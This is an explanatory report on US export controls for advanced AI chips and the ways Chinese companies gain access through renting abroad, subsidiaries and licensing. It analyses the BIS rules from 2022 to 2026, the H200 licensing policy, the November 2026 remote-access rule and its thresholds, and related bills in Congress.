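# Getting access to advanced AI despite export controls: investment, licensing, rented computing and product use

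## What is restricted, and what counts as having access

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted who may obtain the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The restrictions apply mainly to China. American AI companies also refuse customers in some countries and forbid some uses of their models. Chinese companies still get much of the technology in other ways. They rent chips abroad, buy through firms they own, invest in companies that hold the technology, license it, pay to use American models, and train their own models on those models' answers.

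A company has *practical access* to an AI capability if it can use the capability for its own purposes, whether or not it owns the chips or the model. For example, a laboratory in Beijing that trains its model on rented machines in Malaysia has access to chips it will never own. Owning chips also doesn't guarantee access, since a firm without a power supply can't run them. Export law developed to control who possesses physical goods, which causes a good part of the difficulty in controlling AI.

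### Four things to withhold, three ways to withhold them

Chips are the physical layer. The chips at issue here are processors, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia, that perform the vast number of multiplications AI depends on. Because they are physical goods, they can be counted, and customs officers can stop them at a border.

Computing time is the use of chips by the hour. The chips stay in a data centre, and the customer sends programs and data over a network and gets back the results. People in the industry call this remote access, or "compute".

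Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains how they are produced. Developers first design a model's architecture, which cannot yet produce meaningful output. They then feed it large quantities of data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The architecture and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can work them out more easily than it could train new weights, so most of the model's value is in the weights. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer.

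Outputs are the text, computer code, images and actions in software that a model returns. A customer gets them through a product such as a chatbot, or through an API, which is an interface that lets software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. Neither gives the customer access to the weights.

A company can use each layer to get the next. If it has chips, it has computing time. With computing time, data and skilled staff, it can train a model's weights, and with the weights and some computing time, it can produce as many outputs as it likes. Going in the other direction is harder, but companies can attempt it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

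The US government's main instrument is the export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Sellers must apply to BIS for a licence before shipping items on the control list to certain countries or customers. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the application unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case" review, BIS doesn't start out leaning towards refusal. The rules still apply after an item leaves the United States, so they cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US can regulate a processor shipped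 from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia even if it never enters the United States.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, screens foreign purchases of stakes in American businesses. It can attach conditions to a deal, and the President can block one. This matters for AI because an investor may gain a board seat, technical information or influence over which customers the company serves, even if no goods are exported.

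Cloud companies and model developers set their own terms of service, which specify by contract whom they will serve and for what purposes. They close the accounts of customers who break the terms, and they can tighten or relax the terms at any time without government involvement.

These instruments don't match the layers neatly. Export licences suit chips, but they were a poor fit for computing time because BIS had long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server, without downloading it or receiving any code, has not received an export. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. By the same reasoning, an ordinary request to a chatbot isn't an export either, so the provider's terms are the main restriction on outputs.

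### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS released the first of the chip rules on 7 October 2022. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials placed controls on advanced computing chips, on computers that contain them and on certain machines for making chips. They also tightened the rules on items destined for supercomputers and semiconductor factories. (Without the controls on machines, China could have answered by manufacturing equivalent chips at home.)

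The Bureau of Industry and Security gave almost no notice. According to its announcement, the equipment restrictions applied from the day of release, and limits on Americans who support certain Chinese chip factories followed five days later. Companies complained, and a year later officials replied in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. Their reply implies that a control on sales does not affect what the buyer already has.

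BIS said it was restricting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, and reasoned that AI models trained on the restricted chips could help design weapons. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader aim. It presents the whole series of rules as an effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for frontier models, both civilian and military, in a contest that is also economic. Whether a given route around the rules defeats their purpose depends a good deal on which of these aims is meant.

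The 2023 rule took effect on 17 November and changed who counts as a restricted buyer. A control based on the place of delivery leaves a gap, because a Chinese company can take delivery in Singapore. BIS therefore extended the licence requirement to many more countries and added a headquarters test. It would presume denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China), wherever the buyer operated. It would presume approval for other buyers in the newly covered countries.

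In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced "closed" models (those whose developers do not publish the weights), to any user in any country. BIS argued for controlling both because a country needs large clusters of chips to train such a model, but could steal or buy the weights instead. Officials were to weigh each application by destination, by the quantity of computing power or the performance of the model, and by the security that the recipient promised. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights.

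Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted at the time that the text of the regulations had not changed. For eighteen months the EAR contained a worldwide licence requirement that enforcement officials had been told not to enforce. Morrison Foerster adds that there was uncertainty about the parts of the rule that only codified older guidance.

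The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced the first licence requirement for data centres renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rescission removed the separate export classification for model weights, so closed models are now kept out of Chinese hands mostly by their developers' security and choice of customers.

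The November rule calls the chips "advanced SI semiconductors". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", but it means AI in general, not machines cleverer than people. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the new term in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and that it exempts old rules and contracts. So the January 2026 rule on chip exports uses the term "AI commodities", while the November rule uses "SI items". The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

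### The H200 policy of January 2026

Between those two dates, on 15 January 2026, BIS loosened the controls on some chips for China and Macau, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. The best known of these chips is the Nvidia H200. It was no longer among the most advanced chips by then, but it was still far better than anything Nvidia had previously had a realistic chance of being allowed to sell there.

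A chip qualifies under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, and the H200's TPP is very close to that. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory.

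The exporter has to satisfy a long list of conditions before BIS will even consider the application on its merits:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and the exporter reports how many units it has shipped to customers there.
- The sale will delay no American customer's order and will take no factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau stay at or below half of the shipments to customers in the United States.
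- The deal involves no prohibited military or weapons use and no party on a US restricted list.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips over a network. The exporter lists any remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and no financial interest in the deal, tests a sample from every shipment on American soil.

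China may take up to half as many of a chip as American customers do. If American customers take 100,000, China may take 50,000, which is a third of the combined total. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as reserving at least half of the supply for the American market, which makes it sound a little looser than it is. There is no absolute ceiling, so the volume China may take rises with American sales.

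The President had said that H200 sales would go ahead if the United States received 25% of the revenue. On 14 January, the White House accompanied the policy with a 25% tariff on imported chips in the same performance range, with exemptions for chips that stay in the United States for use there. Because the laboratory tests must take place in the United States, a chip made abroad has to enter the country before going to China, and the tariff can be charged at that point.

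BIS still presumes denial for more powerful chips, for other arms-embargoed countries, for reexports to China from third countries, and for Chinese-owned companies outside China. So a Chinese company may now get a licence for H200s in its Shanghai data centre, while its subsidiary in Singapore would face a presumption of denial for the same chip. This makes more sense if the concern is losing track of chips as they pass through intermediaries than if it is China's total computing power. BIS expected about a hundred more licence applications a year.

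The conditions extend to what happens after delivery, where they are weakest. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, judges in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that they remain difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. A laboratory in the United States can measure a chip's speed before it leaves, but nobody has described an equally good way to check, a year later, who has been logging in to it.

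### Avoidance, breach of contract and breach of law

Journalists and officials use "evasion" for at least three different things, and the differences matter both for fairness and for policy.

Lawful avoidance means benefiting from a restricted item in a way the rules permit. Renting was the leading example. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent the same chip in a third country. When BIS finally acted, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented the change as ensuring that restrictions "cannot be circumvented" through data centres in third countries. "Circumvented" fairly describes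 the effect on the policy, but it does not mean that customers who relied on BIS's published opinion broke the law.

Breach of contract means doing what a provider's terms forbid, such as opening an account from a country the provider does not serve or, under some contracts, using a model's answers to train a competing model. The provider can close the account and perhaps sue. Unless the user has also committed fraud or broken some other law, they have committed no offence against the state, and the government has no licence to revoke.

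Exporting a controlled chip without a required licence, lying in a licence application, and passing chips on to a forbidden user all break the law. The seller or a middleman often commits the breach, while the company that ends up using the chips may be beyond the reach of American courts. Many of these rules depend on "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to look. Morgan Lewis warns exporters that a customer's signed promise will not outweigh other signs that the promise is false, and points to recent enforcement cases.

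From November 2026 the same rental contract may need a licence, so conduct that was lawful avoidance in October can break the law the following spring. When a Chinese buyer of H200s promises to screen its remote users, BIS grants the licence partly on the basis of that promise, and it carries more legal weight than a clause in a cloud company's terms. The legal status of some earlier data-centre deals is also disputed. BIS's statements about such deals, issued with the November rule, are "significant but contestable" according to Morrison Foerster. Until a court or BIS settles the matter, some of those deals can be called lawful only on the reading that most of the industry had relied on.

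### Five questions to ask of any route

Legality says little about how useful a route is. A perfectly legal subscription may give its user next to nothing of strategic value, and so may a smuggled crate of old chips. Five questions get closer to it:

1. How much capability does the route give, compared with owning the same thing?
2. Who can cut it off, and how quickly?
3. Who can see what the user is doing?
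4. What does the user keep after the access ends?
5. Which uses does the route permit?

One Chinese company might own a thousand H200s in Shanghai, with a licence, while another rents the same number in a data centre in Malaysia. Each has an aggregate TPP (the combined TPP of all the chips) of about 16 million, above the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule on renting begins to apply.

The owner and the renter have the same computing capability per hour, provided the rental company has connected the rented chips as one cluster. Over ninety days, each can use 2.16 million chip-hours. Unlike the owner, the renter could instead take 4,000 chips for three weeks and finish its training run sooner. It may also find better chips, because the 21,000 ceiling limits what an exporter can hope to ship to China, and a data centre elsewhere may hold a newer generation. The owner, however, never has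 to wait behind other customers.

The two differ most in how far others can cut off their access. Nvidia can refuse the Shanghai company spare parts, software support or the next model of chip, and BIS can refuse the next licence, but the thousand chips the company already has will keep working until they wear out. In Malaysia, the provider can end the renter's access when the contract runs out, or sooner if a government presses it to.

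The Malaysian and Shanghai cases also differ in what outsiders can see. The Malaysian operator knows who pays (or at least the name the customer gave), how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and officials can ask it for this information. It may not know what the customer is computing. In Shanghai the American government has the paperwork from the licence application and the chip test, plus whatever the buyer chooses to report.

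The difference between what a renter and an owner keep is smaller than one would expect. When the lease ends, the renter loses the machines but can keep the weights of any model it has trained, and no one can take them back. A government that cuts off a renter a week after a training run ends therefore protects very little. An owner keeps both the weights and the chips, so it can start training the next model right away.

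Both companies face formal restrictions on how they use the chips. The H200 licence bars the owner in Shanghai from military and weapons work and from lending the chips to blacklisted parties. The renter must follow its contract and any laws that bind its provider. Violations by the renter are more likely to be discovered, because a suspicious provider can ask questions, and it can also switch the machines off. The owner mostly polices itself.

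How much it matters whether a company rents or owns its chips depends on what it wants them for. It may need them for only a few months to train one model, and renting will do nearly as well as owning. If it runs a public chatbot, it needs chips for as long as the chatbot has users, and the chips' owner has leverage over it throughout.

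## Renting restricted chips in another country

### Why renting was lawful

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could simply rent them abroad. An operator in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan would buy the chips, install them in its own data centre and sell the Chinese company remote access to them.

The export rules did not cover this arrangement because they apply to shipments of goods. Whether a server maker needed a licence to send chips to an operator in Kuala Lumpur depended on the destination and the buyer. Malaysia was not among the countries for which the 2023 rule required a licence, and a Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent passed the headquarters test. The company in Beijing that later logged in to the machines had bought a service rather than goods, and BIS's 2009 advisory opinion put that kind of service outside the regulations.

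The 2009 position suited the computing of its time. A customer who ran payroll software on a distant server learned nothing about how to build the server, and few customers could do anything dangerous with the computing time they rented. Most controlled goods also can't be used without possessing them. AI chips are different because developers want them for the trained models they produce, and a trained model is a file that can be sent across a border in minutes.

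The permission had limits. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance warning that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for a Chinese company's weapons or military-intelligence work. Most of the industry considered ordinary commercial training lawful.

### What Chinese companies rented

Because nobody needed a licence, BIS had no applications to count, and most of what the public knows about particular deals comes from the press.

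INF Tech, a fairly small AI company in Shanghai, gained the use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a data centre in Indonesia. Blackwell is the generation after the H200, and applications to export it to China face a presumption of denial even under the looser policy of January 2026. The rental market was evidently open to more than the few Chinese giants that can build their own data centres.

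Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, made a much larger deal. It arranged through a Japanese provider to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 Blackwell chips for about $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip. That is more than the chip alone costs, but the price also has to cover the building, electricity, network and staff. At three dollars per chip-hour, $80,000 would pay for about three years of continuous use. A customer making a commitment this large is using rented machines as a substitute for its own data centre, not just to meet a temporary rise in demand.

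ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has also rented chips in Southeast Asia. Alibaba, the online retailer that develops the Qwen family of models, reportedly did so through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed was still expanding shortly before the rules changed. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) includes a photograph of a large Megaspeed site under construction in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia, on 22 October.

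Megaspeed is also the reason chip rental became front-page news. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia for more than three decades, admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect the company of passing on Nvidia chips. Officials have also accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that China denies this and that Huang told Congress he had not shared sensitive information.

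Accounts of Megaspeed tend to conflate two accusations. The first is that it rented chips in Malaysia to Alibaba, which was legal until the November rule, as the industry read the rules. The second is that it sent restricted chips on to China without a licence, which would have been illegal all along. An inspector counting the chips in a data centre could detect only the second, because the centre could supply computing to a Chinese laboratory while still holding every chip it bought.

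In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes that Chinese firms dominate the rental market in the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). If that is right, a rule against renting to them would hurt much of the region's data-centre business, not just a few opportunistic deals. A later section covers the total capacity Chinese firms rent.

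### The rule of November 2026

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that it was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls it the first policy response to the Huang scandal, although Wiley's lawyers describe it as long awaited. As an "interim final" rule, it binds companies immediately, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027, so some of its terms may change.

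The rule requires a licence to export a chip, reexport it or transfer it within a country when the party doing so knows that the chip will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. The rule identifies those customers by the same headquarters test as the 2023 rule, so they are mainly Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. Renting itself does not require a licence, because BIS has kept its old principle that computing time is not an export and restricts rentals by controlling the chips. The restriction covers data centres in every country and includes access that the customer gets indirectly, for instance through a reseller.

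BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than its treatment of ownership. If Tencent tried to buy B200s for its own data centre, whether in Shenzhen or Osaka, the application would face a presumption of denial, but a Japanese company's application to rent the same chips to Tencent would not. The rule therefore allows large rental deals, but BIS must approve each one.

**"Knowledge"** includes awareness that something is highly probable, as it does elsewhere in the EAR. A distributor that sells thousands of chips to a new operator whose only known customer is a Chinese internet company can hardly claim ignorance. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

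**Later changes of use.** An exporter may sell in good faith to an operator that has no Chinese customers, and the operator may sign one a year later. The rule also covers this case. According to Morrison Foerster, it treats a switch from a permitted use to renting above the threshold as a transfer that needs its own licence, even if the company that now holds the chips had no part in the original sale. The chips do not have to move. This is where the rule comes closest to regulating the rental contract itself, since signing up the customer triggers the licence requirement.

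The EAR's *de minimis* provisions normally exempt a foreign product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts. The November rule removes that exemption for this purpose, so an assembler in Taiwan who builds American chips into a server cannot avoid the EAR by arguing that the server as a whole is a foreign product.

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP. The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A digital connection is enough to link them. Without this provision, an operator could stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's machines between neighbouring buildings.

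**Existing services.** A data centre that was already supplying such a volume to Chinese customers has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for one that has all the chips it wants and two years left on a contract with a Chinese customer.

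**Recommender systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which product or video to show next, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. This exemption matters a good deal to companies like ByteDance, whose main business is such a system. It depends on what the customer does with the chips, which is hard to verify. A cluster that trains a video recommender can also train a language model, and the operator often cannot see what its customer's programs are doing.

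The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the eventual users are. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. Shipments to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the companies involved file monthly reports.

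The two requirements are separate. If a Malaysian operator wants chips to serve Malaysian banks, its supplier needs a licence because of the destination. An American cloud company in Malaysia can import the same chips without a licence, but renting a thousand B200s to ByteDance requires one because of the customer. Japan is not on the list of five, so an operator there can import chips freely until it takes on large Chinese customers. The Tencent deal would therefore fall under the control on renting but not under the country list.

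Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also promises to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and to consider imposing import restrictions or further licence requirements on them, or lowering their standing in the American export-control system. The rule makes it harder for chip designers in the restricted countries to have their own advanced chips made abroad, which would otherwise have been an obvious substitute for renting Nvidia's.

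### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Nvidia's published speeds can be used to convert this number into chips, which makes it easier to understand. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, which gives a TPP of 36,000. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high because it assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros and the chip can skip them, but the export rules don't count that increase.

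Dividing 12 million by these figures gives a threshold of 758 H100s or 334 B200s. The threshold is also 758 for the H200, which calculates at the same speed as the H100. Nvidia's largest rack systems use a version of Blackwell that is about a tenth faster than the B200, which lowers the threshold to about 300 chips.

The threshold amounts to a small installation. Nvidia's standard server holds eight chips, so 334 B200s fill 42 servers, which together draw well under a megawatt. Garcia Herrero writes that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. That is correct as a statement about size, but only computing power supplied to Chinese customers counts towards the threshold, so a huge data centre with one small Chinese tenant may stay below it.

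The TPP of such a cluster also limits how much training it can do. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so 12 million TPP equals 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17, whichever chips supply it. Training never uses a chip's full speed, because the chips wait for data and for each other. If the cluster achieves 40% of its peak, which is fairly typical for a well-run training job, it performs 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the total over that period is 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

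The same assumptions give the following figures for the two deals:

| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s or 334 B200s | 12 million | 1 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| INF Tech, 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Tencent, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

These estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations from the same chips. Frequent breakdowns, or spending half the time on experiments, would leave far fewer operations for the final model. The multiple in the INF Tech row is based on all the chips being B200s. It would be nearly eight if they were the faster version.

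The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, when the model was close to the best in the world. DeepSeek says the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 758 H100s supplies 1.64 million chip-hours in 90 days, so it would need about five months to match that total. Leading developers now use far more computing power than DeepSeek did then. A customer at the threshold could therefore still train a respectable model by the standards of two years ago, though slowly, but could not train one of today's leading models.

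Both of the reported deals are well above the line. It is hard to argue that the rule misses the transactions that provoked it.

The grace period for existing services is also 90 days. If 15,000 B200s were already running for Tencent when the rule took effect, they could perform about 10^26 operations before the deadline, enough to complete a large training run. Tencent would then have the model's weights even if the provider's licence application were denied.

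### What the rule leaves open

A customer can stay under the threshold and still do a lot of computing, because the threshold limits how much computing power a data centre supplies at one time, not how long the customer may use it. A Chinese company that rents 333 B200s for a year can perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly three times the number used to train DeepSeek V3. The wait is a real disadvantage in a field where a model can look dated after six months. But for a university group, a start-up, or a company that wants to adapt an existing model to its own products, 333 chips may be enough.

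It is also unclear whether the 12 million threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined. BIS's summary refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" in a restricted country, which suggests a separate allowance for each customer. Morrison Foerster describes a data centre that exceeds the threshold in what it provides to "companies" there, which suggests a combined total. A data centre with ten Chinese tenants renting 300 B200s each would need no licence on the first reading but would be at nine times the limit on the second. The firm says the industry should consider commenting on both the threshold and how use is added up before January.

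The largest customers would find it hard to stay below the threshold by splitting their work among data centres with no links between them. Replacing the Tencent deal this way would take about 46 data centres. INF Tech would need seven, which would be inconvenient but conceivable.

Training a single large model across scattered sites is also slow. In ordinary training, every group of chips must exchange its corrections to the model after each step, and a step takes seconds. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of corrections in 16-bit form is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers can exchange corrections much less often, with some loss of quality or added complexity. But sites that work together this way start to resemble linked data centres under the rule, which counts digital connections. It is unclear how BIS would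 treat a link that the customer set up without the operators' knowledge.

Much of an AI company's work doesn't need such links. Answering users' questions, producing synthetic training data and running small experiments can all be split into independent jobs. A company that moves these jobs abroad in small batches frees its chips at home for training. The threshold is therefore probably a better barrier against foreign training runs than against the use of foreign computing power in general. BIS says it is concerned with both training and running advanced models.

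Hidden customers are a harder problem, because the scheme depends on data-centre operators finding out who their customers are and reporting it truthfully. An operator sees a company name, a payment and a network address, and may be dealing with a reseller rather than the people who use the machines. To address this, the rule covers indirect access and treats high probability as knowledge. Those provisions work when the signs are plain, as when a company with no products and no history orders thousands of chips. They are much less effective when the customer is a plausible business with real offices in Singapore. The operator has a commercial reason not to investigate closely, and American investigators, who have limited means of questioning its staff, can put pressure on it mainly through its need for more chips.

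The headquarters test has its own weakness, because it depends on where a company is based. Read literally, it does not restrict a firm founded by Chinese engineers and backed by Chinese investors if the firm's ultimate parent is in Singapore, even though BIS wants operators to look at ownership and control. The next section covers such companies.

Finally, the control appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, although BIS describes it as applying to data centres "wherever located". The licence requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a country, and the EAR defines the last as a change of user or use inside a foreign country. Sending a chip from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. On this reading, a Chinese company can still rent any number of chips in Virginia, provided the cloud company accepts it as a customer and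 no other restriction, such as a blacklisting, applies. The gap probably exists because BIS based the control on its power over the movement of goods, and renting out a chip in Virginia does not move it out of the country.

### The Remote Access Security Act

To address that last gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, so that the government could control remote access to restricted items the way it controls exports, reexports and transfers.

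Under the November rule, officials can require a licence only if they can tie it to a chip's movement or a change in its use. The bill would let them require one based on a foreign customer's access to the chip over a network, wherever the chip is. BIS could then regulate a data centre in Virginia on the same terms as one in Johor. It would also have a stronger legal position if an operator argued in court that the agency had interpreted the word "transfer" too broadly. However, the bill would not restrict access by itself, because BIS would still have to write rules that use the new power.

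The bill went to the Senate, and the idea behind it has since reappeared in the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld report that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026 and that the House could vote within days. They cite Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, as saying that it would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The defence bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Dave McCormick backs the language on remote access, which is part of the AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to it.

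McGuire's description suggests a stronger measure than the January House bill, one that would require officials to act rather than just allow them to. Its practical effect would depend on the wording. A Commerce Secretary might say that the requirement already exists in the November rule and leave the data centres in Virginia as they are. Even so, a statute would be harder to undo, because only Congress could repeal it. A later administration could drop the November rule as easily as the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before anyone had enforced it.

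The defence bill is a good way to get a measure passed, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Individual provisions can still be removed, however. Faisal recalls that Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's bill.

### The first weeks under the rule

Governments in Southeast Asia responded quickly and cautiously. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators on 18 November that they should comply with the US chip rules. Singapore's government said it was studying the details and talking to American officials. It added, in a statement quoted in Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026), that it does not condone companies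 using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. Neither government had much to gain from defying Washington, because BIS had just threatened penalties for countries that ignore violations.

Malaysia has the most to lose. AsiaOne puts investment in its data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. Data centres and cloud computing drew 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. Mustaffa reports that investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks, especially in projects that count on demand from Chinese firms. A bank that finances a data centre wants to know that the tenant will still be paying in five years, and a tenant whose lease depends on an American licence offers little assurance of that. This caution may turn out to be one of the rule's stronger effects, because lenders can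 hold up a data centre long before any official refuses a licence application.

BIS's part is harder to judge this early. The deadline for existing services has not yet passed, and the licensing decisions that will show how strict "case-by-case" review is are not yet visible. If officials approve most applications, Chinese companies will keep renting much as before, though with more paperwork, and American officials will know more about who is renting what.

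Faisal reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits. The Chip Security Act, another of the bills attached to the defence package, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Such tools should help against smuggling, but a rented chip is at its declared location, so recording that location doesn't help identify who has been using it.

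## Buying through subsidiaries and part-owned companies

A Chinese internet company can set up a subsidiary in Malaysia or Japan, have it buy chips there, and use them over a network from Beijing. Unlike with rented chips, there is no provider that can end the lease. The host government can still inspect or seize the chips, but otherwise the parent company gets nearly all the benefits of having them in China. It could also smuggle them into China later, which may be why BIS is stricter about a subsidiary buying chips than about a large rental.

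### Three ways to classify a buyer

Many export controls use a place-of-business test, which depends on where the buyer operates and takes delivery. The test is easy to apply because shipping documents usually show the location, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Osaka passes it.

The headquarters test depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is based. BIS has applied it to advanced chips since November 2023. For these rules China includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster point out, so moving a headquarters from Shenzhen to Hong Kong doesn't affect the result. The place of incorporation doesn't matter either, so Alibaba and Tencent count as Chinese even though their parent companies are registered in the Cayman Islands. The test also doesn't depend on who the parent's shareholders are. TikTok's chief executive told Congress in 2023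 that global investors owned about 60% of ByteDance, but ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, so its subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

Under an ownership test, restrictions extend to a buyer once restricted parties together own a set share of it, usually half. The US Treasury has long used a fifty percent test for financial sanctions. BIS adopted one for exports in September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later. The AI company Anthropic applies its own version to customers of its Claude models.

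### A year of doubt about foreign subsidiaries

For about a year, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. The test should have settled whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could buy advanced chips without a licence.

Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains how the confusion arose. The export classification divides advanced chips into a more powerful class "a" and a less powerful class "b". The 2023 rule applied the headquarters test to both. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for class "a" into a worldwide licence requirement, since a separate provision for Chinese subsidiaries was redundant if every buyer in the world needed a licence. When BIS said four months later that it would not enforce the rule, exporters wondered whether the older requirement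 still applied to class "a" chips.

The requirement for class "b" had never moved, so it still applied. Under the interpretation most favourable to buyers, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence for a mid-range chip but not for a more advanced Blackwell chip.

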